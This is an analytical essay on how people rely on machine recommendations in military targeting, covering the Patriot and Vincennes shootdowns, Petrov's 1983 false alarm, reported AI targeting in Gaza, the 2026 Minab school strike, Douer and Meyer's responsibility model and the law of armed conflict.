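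The crew could have waited, and the Board thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile, and Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Given their training and what they could see, it is hard to say that they relied on the symbol more than they had reason to. The people who set the criteria and wrote the training had more opportunity to prevent the error than the crew did.

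In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) emphasizes training even more. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the laboratory's review of its 2003 accidents. He writes that the Army trusted the system naively and did not prepare its crews to oversee it. There were anecdotal reports of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War, and after the war the Army reduced both the experience of its crews and their training. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in the explanation, but the Board's remarks on training support him.

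The two accounts differ on what the crew decided. Hawley describes an Army that relied on Patriot's automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, whereas the Ministry of Defence describes a crew that chose to launch. If the battery was in automatic mode, the crew had a minute to cancel the shot, and doing nothing would have had the same result as agreeing with the machine.

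### The second Patriot accident

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. This order was in force when radar interference created a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered the launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

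An Army board decided that the officer had enough evidence to abort the shot after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. Either way, the accident is a poor example of fallback evidence, because on Hawley's account nobody judged the recommendation good enough to fire on; the officer misunderstood what his order would do.

Hawley counts these two accidents among 11 Patriot engagements in the war, so 18% of the engagements were errors. That figure doesn't measure how often Patriot's labels were wrong, because it leaves out every label on which nobody fired.

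### The data that the Vincennes crew misread

Fifteen years before the Patriot crew believed a wrong label, the crew of USS Vincennes misidentified an airliner despite having accurate data on their consoles. On 3 July 1988, while exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus that had just taken off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. All 290 people on board died.

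The official American investigation, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led in 1988, found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, collected correct data on the airliner but never labelled it an airliner. The ship's recordings show that Aegis tracked an aircraft climbing steadily along a civil airway and received a transponder code of a kind that civil and military aircraft both use. Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft, and the crew themselves identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The investigation therefore only partly supports the common claim that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew ignored it.

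The error began when an operator reported a second transponder code, of a kind that only military aircraft send. The recordings contain no such reply from Flight 655. Fogarty thought the operator's equipment was probably still querying the area around the airfield, which Iranian military aircraft also used, and picked up a reply from one of them. Once the crew believed they were tracking an F-14, some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship, though the recorded altitude kept rising. Fogarty suggested that under stress they had unconsciously made the data fit the attack they expected.

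Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. It was approaching his ship and did not respond to repeated radio warnings. One of his officers had suggested it might be a commercial flight. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat. Rogers had several sources of information, but his own crew's mistaken reports were the most alarming. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

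The consoles showed altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking into a display that would show this directly. It is therefore too simple to say that the crew rejected the machine. The case is also not one of algorithm aversion, because Aegis never recommended treating the aircraft as civilian.

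### A satellite alarm with nothing to confirm it

In the Soviet case, by contrast, the machine did supply a conclusion, and the officer on duty refused to accept it. Paul Scharre describes the incident in *Army of None*. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the satellite warning system Oko reported an American missile launch. An attack seemed more likely than usual because the Soviet military had shot down a commercial airliner bound for Seoul three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation.

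Oko soon reported four more launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he told them it was false. In later interviews, including with the *Washington Post* in 1999, he said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which he considered unfinished, and nothing else had confirmed the launches.

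Petrov's best reason to doubt the warning was probably the number of missiles. If, say, one real first strike in 100 began with about five missiles, but one false alarm in five showed about that many, a report of five missiles would be 20 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. A report of hundreds of launches from the same system would have been much harder to dismiss. Petrov had no second sensor to consult, but he knew enough about nuclear strategy to judge whether the report made sense.

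The lack of confirmation was a weaker reason, at least at first. Ground radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above their horizon, some minutes after launch. Until then, they would have shown nothing even if the attack was real, just as the Patriot battery could receive no Mode 1 reply even if an aircraft was friendly. The lack of detections became evidence against an attack only as more time passed.

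Much of this account depends on Petrov's memory. The story became public in the 1990s, mainly through him and his former commander, General Yury Votintsev, and the Soviet inquiry's files are not public. Later accounts blame sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the alarm. Petrov said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported the alarm as genuine. He made the right call on very little evidence, but the record does not establish the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war.

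### How much did reviewers in Gaza have besides the nomination?

Petrov judged one alarm, whereas in Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly reviewed thousands of nominations from two systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, scores individual people on how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. No inquiry into either system has been published, so nearly everything known about their use comes from unnamed officers and statements by the Israeli military.

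In April 2024, Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that six intelligence officers had told him Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The military had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. After that, the officers said, nobody required them to examine the intelligence behind each nomination. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on a target. The main check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in those roles.

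If a tenth of 37,000 nominations were wrong, Lavender marked 3,700 people by mistake. If a fifth of them were women, checking that each target was male would remove 740 and leave 2,960 men, lowering the error rate from 10% to about 8%. A check like this can be quick, independent and accurate and still miss most of the errors, because most of the wrong nominations pass it, just as the correct ones do.

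The Israeli military rejected this account and denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the military's own rules. The two sides therefore disagree about both what the system produced and how people used it.

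Later reporting also complicates the first account. In December 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the military had originally required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction and had reduced this to one when the war began. If that rule was generally followed, most reviewers had some evidence besides the nomination and the target's sex. But the newspaper reported that some poorly trained soldiers had attacked people without any corroboration. Practice may have varied between units, so the accounts could all be partly true.

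Even one supporting item might not have been independent of the software's recommendation. Abraham's sources said Lavender drew on mass surveillance, including phone data, so an analyst who confirmed a nomination by finding a suspicious phone contact might have found the same contact that had raised the score. Neither the military nor the reporters have published which data the software used for individual targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether the check added any evidence.

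Less detail is available about the reviews for Gospel. In November 2023 the Israeli military said on its website that the aim was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Reviewers could achieve this by copying every recommendation, so it is an odd goal if they are there to catch mistakes.

### An old database entry in Iran

The American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, raises the same question about what reviewers checked, and the main facts are less disputed. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. It draws on anonymous officials who worked on the Pentagon's unpublished investigation.

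The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. Staff at US Central Command loaded this entry and those for other possible targets into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data feeds and supports every step from choosing targets to directing forces. The recommended targets for the first day included the site. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

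On this account, the decisive error was already in the database when Maven processed it. No reported finding suggests that image-recognition software misidentified the school as a barracks. Maven's recommendation contained no new evidence about who was using the building, but it made the old database entry look like the result of a new analysis.

Early speculation about the Minab school strike focused on the language model Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites the newspaper's reporting that the strike did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in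 choosing the target.

Much better information was available. Commercial satellite images showed that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Air Force Times cites a Reuters investigation that found the school had a website and was active on social media. An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The information never reached the people who needed it, much like the wider air picture that the Patriot crew lacked.

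It is less clear which images the targeting staff used. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a *New York Times* report that their imagery was about seven years old and did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the other findings, because an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch. Perhaps the imagery was older than reported, or nobody looked closely enough to notice them.

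According to the officials, some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know where this expectation came from. Film readers in the mammography study seem to have treated unmarked X-rays in a similar way. If Maven did not check how old an entry was, the lack of a warning was not evidence that the entry was current.

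Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but added that users often develop expectations that differ from the contract. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence, and it has already flagged some inconsistencies. This suggests that an automatic check was feasible, but it doesn't show that Maven malfunctioned in February.

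Human reviewers could have made the same check. They had more time than they would have had with an incoming missile, since the target was a building that had been on file for years. If comparing an entry with a recent image took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for a team of 20 analysts. The order for an overwhelming first day shortened the time available, but a country that is choosing when to start a war can usually delay it by a day.

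*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence had been ignored. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Such reviews had been routine in recent years, though not mandatory. Officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

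### What the Minab investigations have established

The strongest evidence about the cause of the strike comes from people describing a nonpublic document. In March, Reuters (2026) reported, citing two sources, that outdated targeting data might explain the strike. A *Washington Post* story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited a US official and a person familiar with the targeting, who said that the initial investigation pointed to the US military. These reports partly confirm each other because the journalists had their own sources, although all the sources may have been describing the same preliminary inquiry. Several later articles repeat a single Bloomberg investigation and add no independent evidence.

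| Claim about the Minab strike | Basis | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Preliminary Pentagon inquiry, described by unnamed officials to several news organisations | The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The targeting data were out of date | The same inquiry, supported by satellite images | Widely reported, but the findings are unpublished |
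| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation | Reported finding that outsiders cannot check |
| Officials ignored warnings to re-verify old data | Three unnamed sources speaking to CNN | Allegation |
| A fault in Maven caused the strike | No published evidence | Palantir denies it |

United Nations investigators separately found reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime, partly because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon's own report has been nearly complete for months. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials intended to delay its release until after the November midterms at the earliest. The Pentagon had still not given a cause for the strike on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий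 завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news page relaying a report from *The Atlantic*.

Minab does not represent every strike that killed civilians in this war. A letter of 8 October from the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) to the defence secretary lists two others. In Kuhestak, where five people died at a wedding, one of six weapons aimed at a nearby communications complex reportedly missed. If so, the weapon or its delivery failed, and better targeting data would not have prevented the miss. The Pentagon denies responsibility for the other strike, which hit a youth sports hall in Lamerd, and the letter does not mention old data in that case.

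### Which cases show fallback use?

The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case. The Patriot crew had the system's label for the aircraft, no working link to the wider air picture, no way to receive one of the two friendly codes, and about a minute to decide. They relied mostly on the label because they could not get the missing evidence in time. Petrov was in a similar position, but he did not treat the alarm as conclusive. His case shows that a person with no second sensor may still be able to test a recommendation against background knowledge, which the Patriot crew's training had not given them.

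The Vincennes case does not belong in this group, because the crew had correct data and several other sources, and people made the wrong identification. The F-18 case does not belong either, because the officer did not mean to fire.

If the officials' account is right, the old entry and Maven's recommendation did supply most of the evidence at Minab, but mainly because nobody checked them against other evidence that was easy to find. Nobody checked because of haste, disconnected databases and a mistaken belief that the software would catch such errors. Whether Gaza was similar depends on whose account is accurate. Officers who approved a name after 20 seconds were using Lavender as fallback evidence, even if they had access to a full intelligence file. Lavender was not fallback evidence for officers who had a separate human source for each name, as long as it had not already used that source.

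That leaves one well-documented engagement in which people followed a machine's recommendation because they had little other evidence. Even there, the Army was partly responsible for that lack of evidence, because it had sent the battery into action before the battery's communications equipment arrived.

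## How much of the decision is still the human's?

The Patriot crew chose to launch, but most of their evidence for doing so came from the symbol on their display. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate a person's causal responsibility in such decisions, meaning the share of the outcome that depends on what the person contributed. Causal responsibility is distinct from blame or legal liability.

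Suppose someone tries to predict an operator's decisions from the machine's recommendations alone. If the predictions are always right, the operator adds nothing to the machine's output. If the recommendations don't help with the predictions at all, the decisions are entirely the operator's.

### Measuring what the machine leaves open

The model measures uncertainty as entropy, which is the negative sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that probability. If an operator fires in half of all cases, her decision has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. If she fires in 90% of cases, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if she always fires, it is 0.

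With Z for the final action and Y for the machine's recommendation, the model's ratio is:

human share = H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

The denominator is the total uncertainty in the decision. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the recommendation is known. Douer and Meyer write the numerator as H(Z/Y), where the slash means "given" and not division. (Two of their later papers also misprint its expansion as H(X,Y) − H(X), with X for the human's choice. The 2018 paper has the correct version, H(X,Y) − H(Y).)

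Suppose a machine flags half of all cases. If the operator always agrees with it, her share of the decision is 0. If she agrees 90% of the time, with flagged and unflagged cases alike, she still acts on half of all cases, so the total uncertainty about her decision is 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation reduces that to 0.47 bits, so her share is 0.47. If she agrees 99% of the time, her share is 0.08.

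In the air-defence example, suppose wrongly holding fire is five times as harmful as wrongly firing. The operator calls each of the 140 flagged aircraft by radio and fires on the 55 that don't answer. Her share of the decision is then 44%. If her radio breaks, she has no evidence of her own and falls back on the machine's recommendation. Her best policy is then to fire on all 140, and her share falls to 0, although she has the same authority as before and still presses the button.

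An operator who has a working radio but never uses it, and fires on every flag, also has a share of 0. The model gives her the same share as the operator whose radio is broken, although only she could have done better by using her radio.

### A weapon that needs a human's approval

In Douer and Meyer's main example, a weapon finds and classifies objects, and a person makes the final decision. A fifth of the objects are real targets. The person and the weapon observe different properties of each object, such as its appearance and its radio emissions, and their errors are unrelated.

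The model describes each one's ability by detection sensitivity, which is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average reading for targets and the average for other objects. Someone who favours neither answer is right about 69% of the time with a sensitivity of 1, and about 87% of the time with a sensitivity of 2.3.

The human's share of the decision is below 20% if the machine's sensitivity is more than double the human's, and close to 0 if it is more than triple. When both are equally good, the share is between 40% and 60%. When both are equally poor, it is between 60% and 80%, because a poor machine adds little even to a poor human judgement.

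These shares are the same whether the person must approve each shot or can only cancel it, since she has the same information either way. By this measure, it makes no difference whether the Patriot battery was in automatic mode. But the model doesn't account for time, and a crew with a minute to decide may well cancel fewer shots than it would have declined to approve.

The human's share of the decision can also rise when the human and the machine's designers weigh errors differently. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, a very large difference in priorities raises the share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. For example, if designers set a machine to flag almost anything suspicious, the operator has more left to decide when it flags something. Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles were arguably set this way. A crew that knew this and had other evidence should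 have relied less on the symbol.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". The person contributes much only if she has independent information or is better than the machine at choosing what to do. This is a useful warning, but a high human share of the decision is not a sensible goal in itself, because an easy way to raise it is to give the operator a worse machine.

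### Predictions and behaviour in the laboratory

*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) explains that the model calculates the share of responsibility a rational person would have. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether real people come close to that share.

Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. For each item, they saw a rectangle on a screen and decided whether it represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, and the researchers made the task harder for half the students by increasing the overlap. A red or green light showed how an aid had classified the same item. Every student worked with a weak aid and a good one, for 100 items each, and learned after every item whether the answer was correct. The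 first 50 items with each aid were mainly for practice.

| Student's own ability | Aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the students' share well except when the aid was much better than the student, which is the case most like fallback evidence. A second experiment, with 30 other students of weak ability, gave a similar result for the good aid. The model predicted a share of 12%, but the measured share was 43%. When the researchers set the aid to miss almost no defects, which caused many false alarms, the model predicted 73% and the measured share was 85%.

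Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured averages across the six conditions. This shows that the model ranks situations well, but not that its predicted values are accurate. The measured share rose by only about 6 points for every 10 the model predicted.

The students with weak ability overestimated themselves and gave the good aid too little weight. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the lights. The radiologists who underweighted the AI's predictions made a similar mistake, but the participants in the drone exercise deferred to a robot whose advice was worthless. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the students had practised with feedback on every item, while the drone participants had only the robot's own claims about its ability.

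### Mistakes that count as contributions

Much of the students' 46% share consisted of errors, although it looks like a substantial human role. The details are clearer in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), which repeated the task with 30 students of weak ability. With the good aid, their measured share was 49%. The published averages imply that they overruled this aid on about 15 items in 100, correcting it on four or five and replacing a right answer with a wrong one on about ten. They were right on about 81 items, while the aid alone would have been right on 87. A perfectly rational student would have overruled it on only about two.

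The formula counts any departure from the machine's advice as a human contribution unless the advice predicts it. Suppose a machine assesses 100 cases, flags 50 of them, and is right in 90. Two operators each overrule it on five flagged cases and five unflagged ones. The first overrules it exactly when it is wrong and gets all 100 cases right, while the second overrules it at random and gets about 82 right, but both have a share of 0.47. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends has a share of 0, because the advice fully predicts her actions.

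This problem does not arise in the theoretical model, because a rational operator departs from the machine's recommendation only when her own evidence justifies it. For real operators, the share needs to be reported with other figures, such as how many of the machine's errors they corrected and how many new errors they introduced.

Calculating the human's share also requires the abilities of both human and machine to be known and stable, but jamming can weaken the machine within minutes and fatigue can weaken the operator over a shift. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, extend the approach to changing conditions and warn of a "Responsibility Cliff", where a decline in the human's ability, for instance through fatigue, can sharply change how much the machine influences the decision. An average over a month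 of quiet shifts may therefore be a poor guide to the human's share on the night something went wrong.

### How actors and observers judged the human share

In the 2022 experiment, a second student watched each of the 30 acting students from behind. Both then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much the acting student had contributed. The acting students gave themselves 4.5 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the good one. The observers gave them 4.2 and 3.1, so they adjusted less for the quality of the aid.

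The weak aid was exactly as good as the actors' own eyesight, but the actors rated it below themselves. Observers who saw that aid first rated the two about equally. Douer and Meyer cite their earlier research in a factory control room, where managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified. A commander reviewing an operator's decision could make the same mistake, especially if he hadn't seen how good the machine's advice usually was.

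However, most of these ratings concern contribution, not blame. For example, students rated whether the human relied more on the aid than on his own abilities. In the 2019 experiment, they also rated their agreement that a person using the aid "remains responsible for the classification process". Weak students with the good aid rated their own contribution at 2.5, but their agreement with this statement averaged 4.3. The two ratings aren't strictly comparable, because the wording differs and the second concerns somebody else, but they suggest that people can think someone contributed little and still hold that person responsible.

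### Measuring a single decision

An entropy ratio requires data from many decisions, so an investigator cannot apply it to one shootdown. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two measures for a single event.

One compares three sets of probabilities: those that follow from the machine's output alone, from the human's own information alone, and from both together. The formula is:

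human share = D(both, machine alone) / [D(both, machine alone) + D(both, human alone)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the human's information changes nothing, the share is 0.

In Douer and Meyer's example, an alert alone implies a 72% chance that something is wrong, the human's own observation alone implies 1%, and the two together imply 8%. The combined estimate is at a distance of 0.58 from the alert-only estimate and 0.16 from the human-only estimate, so the human share is 79%. The person dismissed the alert, which turned out to be correct.

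The other measure is how reasonable that action was, given what the person knew. It compares the action's expected value with that of the best one available. Dismissing the alert was the best choice at 8%, so it gets the maximum score of 1 despite the bad outcome. A person can therefore supply most of the information behind a harmful decision and still have decided well.

For the air-defence operator, the aircraft has a 32% chance of being hostile given the machine's flag alone, 17% given radio silence alone, and 65% given both. Her share of the decision is about 40%, but it falls to 0 if the radio is broken, because silence is then not evidence of hostility. The Patriot crew's share would also have been close to 0 if their only evidence besides the software's recommendation was the missing friend-or-foe reply, because the software had already taken that into account.

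Both measures have weaknesses. The share describes how an ideal reasoner would have interpreted the evidence, so somebody who never looked at the alert would get the same 79%. The reasonableness score depends on the units the investigator uses for harm. In the example, acting on the alert is worth 16 points less than dismissing it and scores almost 0. Dividing every payoff by 100 doesn't change the best decision, but it raises the score for acting on the alert to 0.85. An investigator should therefore report the expected harms themselves and how the verdict changes under other assumptions.

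### Feeling in control

An operator may contribute more or less to a decision than she feels she does. Her feelings may affect how she acts, since students in Skitka's flight simulator who said they off-loaded responsibility to the computer also made more errors. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects the sense of agency.

*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, describes how Berberian and colleagues measured people's sense of agency in a flight simulator. Participants had to avoid another aircraft by choosing a command and entering it with buttons, while the amount of automation varied. They then estimated the time between their keypress and a sound that signaled whether they had succeeded. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. According to *The reliability of assistance systems modulates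 the sense of control*, participants' sense of agency fell as automation increased. Their weaker sense of agency may have been accurate, since they were doing less of the task.

The time estimates don't always agree with what people say they feel. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents new psychology research shows* describes an experiment in which people worked alone or with a virtual partner. With the partner present, they said they felt less in control and less responsible, but their time estimates became shorter, which would indicate a stronger sense of agency. At least one of these measures must reflect something other than felt responsibility, so a time estimate alone is weak evidence that an operator feels answerable for a strike.

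*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) presents a task for studying agency and moral decisions with autonomous systems. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino's group had military cadets play drone operators. The cadets decided whether to attack based on whether enemies were present and the risk of collateral damage, and the researchers examined whether the AI's "moral behavior" affected the cadets' decisions and sense of agency. With a log of every recommendation and decision in such a task, researchers could also calculate each cadet's actual share of the decisions and check whether those who felt less responsible had contributed less.

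## Who is answerable when a recommendation was the main evidence?

An air-defence operator with a broken radio who fires at everything the machine flags has no share in the decision by Douer and Meyer's measure. She may still be answerable for it, because the law of armed conflict places its duties on people and states, however much of the evidence came from a machine. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept some of its rules as customary law, which binds every state.

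### What the law requires when evidence is thin

| Rule | Where it comes from | What states disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that a target is military | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | How much military cost makes a check unfeasible |
| In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian | Article 50(1) | How much doubt is enough, and whether danger to troops matters |
| In case of doubt, presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use | Article 52(3) | The same points, and whether the rule binds states outside the treaty |
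| Judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time | Declarations by states and a 1948 judgment | How hard the commander had to look |

Wolf (2025) explains in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that lawyers usually define "feasible" as what is practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. A commander may therefore skip a check that is possible but too burdensome, although the treaty doesn't define "too burdensome".

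States disagree more openly about doubt. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed his information, and that it does not override his duty to protect his troops. France made a similar declaration about the safety of troops in 2001. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law contained this presumption. Since a revision in July 2023, it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates they are military.

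The rule about available information goes back to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he mistakenly believed Soviet troops were close behind him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg still acquitted him on this charge in 1948, because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him.

These rules fit the air-defence operator imperfectly. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions", which may demand slightly less than "everything feasible". The rules also protect civilians, not a state's own side. If anyone in the Patriot crew was answerable for the deaths of the two British airmen, it was under American military law rather than Article 57.

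### Does a nomination count as verification?

Suppose software nominates a house in a town as an enemy command post. A sandstorm has grounded the commander's drones until morning, he has no informants nearby, and the file contains only the nomination. In past checks, 90% of the system's nominations were correct.

The treaty does not list acceptable kinds of evidence, so the output of a well-tested system can count as evidence, as a radar reading does. But the commander can't use the same output both as his reason to suspect the house and as the check on that suspicion. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft argues that an officer who approves a machine's nomination ratifies it without verifying anything, because he cannot see how the model reached its result. That is right when the machine supplies only a label, but it seems too strong when the nomination comes with intercepts and images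 he can examine himself, since an officer can learn something from a photograph without knowing how the camera works.

Some of the verification may also happen before the commander sees the nomination. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians. These stages include deciding which groups are lawful targets, choosing a method and a set of features for recognising their members, classifying each person or object, and finding the targets. Staff who test the software or set the threshold score for nominating a house are therefore taking precautions, or failing to take them. A higher threshold spares more civilians but lets more real targets escape. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and whoever sets the threshold for thousands of strikes has arguably helped to plan all of them.

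Wolf's stages also show that a single nomination may cover only part of what a strike depends on. One program might classify a man as a fighter while another locates him by his phone, and either can be wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, only 81% of strikes will hit a real fighter at the right address.

Israel's official position is that a nomination never stands alone, which would avoid the problem. According to *JUSTICE*, a legal magazine, Israeli procedures confine AI to the early, intelligence-gathering stage, followed by corroboration and legal review. The procedure sounds reassuring, but it does not help the commander in the sandstorm, because his legal adviser has only the same nomination to review.

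### Does scarcity excuse the commander?

The commander does not breach Article 57 by failing to fly a drone tonight if nobody can fly one. The doubt about the house remains, however, and the presumption in Article 52(3) concerns exactly this kind of building. Being unable to check does not give him a reason to strike the house, which will still be there in the morning.

Waiting has drawbacks, and whether a check is feasible depends partly on what it achieves. Suppose the commander has 100 such nominations, 10 of them wrong, and four civilians live in each wrongly nominated house. If a two-hour drone flight over each house would expose eight of the ten mistakes, 200 hours of flying would save 32 people. It would be hard to call that unfeasible unless the drones were very urgently needed elsewhere.

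The case is harder if the software identifies the house as the source of rockets that are hitting the commander's troops. Under the British declaration, he can take the danger to them into account, though the treaty's wording on doubt doesn't mention such danger. The treaty also doesn't give a percentage, so it is unclear whether a 10% chance of error is too much. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether it was reasonable to believe that the target was a combatant. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argue that acceptable doubt depends on the stakes, which is closer to the expected-harm rule for the air-defence operator. Under that rule, she may have to fire when the probability that an aircraft is hostile is only just above 9%. That is too low for a reasonable belief that it is hostile, so the rule can call for an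 attack that would fail the tribunal's test.

Armed forces may also create the shortage of time themselves. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, and warns that this pace can overwhelm the capacity to verify. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), argues that a party choosing a faster method of attack cannot use the resulting lack of time as an excuse.

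This argument is persuasive when the attacker could have waited. It is less clear when speed has military value, as in destroying missile launchers before they move, because feasibility includes military considerations. But the duty to prepare begins before the attack. Wolf quotes a passage from the Yugoslavia tribunal that originated with a committee advising its prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. The passage requires commanders to set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets. A force that buys software to find targets and cuts the staff who check them will have trouble meeting that standard.

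### Could ignoring the machine be the mistake?

The same passage requires a commander to have his forces "use available technical means to properly identify targets". If a reliable program was available and would have recognised the target as a school, he may have breached the duty to verify by not consulting it. The committee also left commanders some discretion over which resources to use and how, so they do not have to consult every program the army owns.

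Article 57 requires precautions to spare civilians, but no article requires an attack. A commander may therefore break the law if he attacks despite a "civilian" warning from a well-tested system, but he breaks no rule about precautions if he holds fire despite a "hostile" label, even if he loses the battle as a result. Article 57(2)(b) also requires him to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. After the Minab school strike, Palantir reportedly added a function to Maven that rechecks old intelligence. A planner who now overrode one of its warnings without looking into it would find it hard to argue that he had done everything feasible.

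### Is decision support the harmless kind of military AI?

Diplomats have spent years debating weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but much less time on software that advises. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that this neglect rests on a mistaken belief that such software merely helps people decide. The joint targeting cycle is the procedure American and NATO forces use to choose targets. Its stages are setting objectives, developing targets, analysing weapons, assigning forces, carrying out the strike and assessing the result. Dorsey and Bo examine Israel's reported use of AI since October 2023 and conclude that these systems increasingly identify, select and nominate targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. They expect speed, system errors and cognitive bias to weaken oversight.

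Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, traces the belief that advice is harmless to the assumption that software errors are not critical because a human will correct them. That assumption is weakest for fallback evidence, since the human has little other evidence for correcting them.

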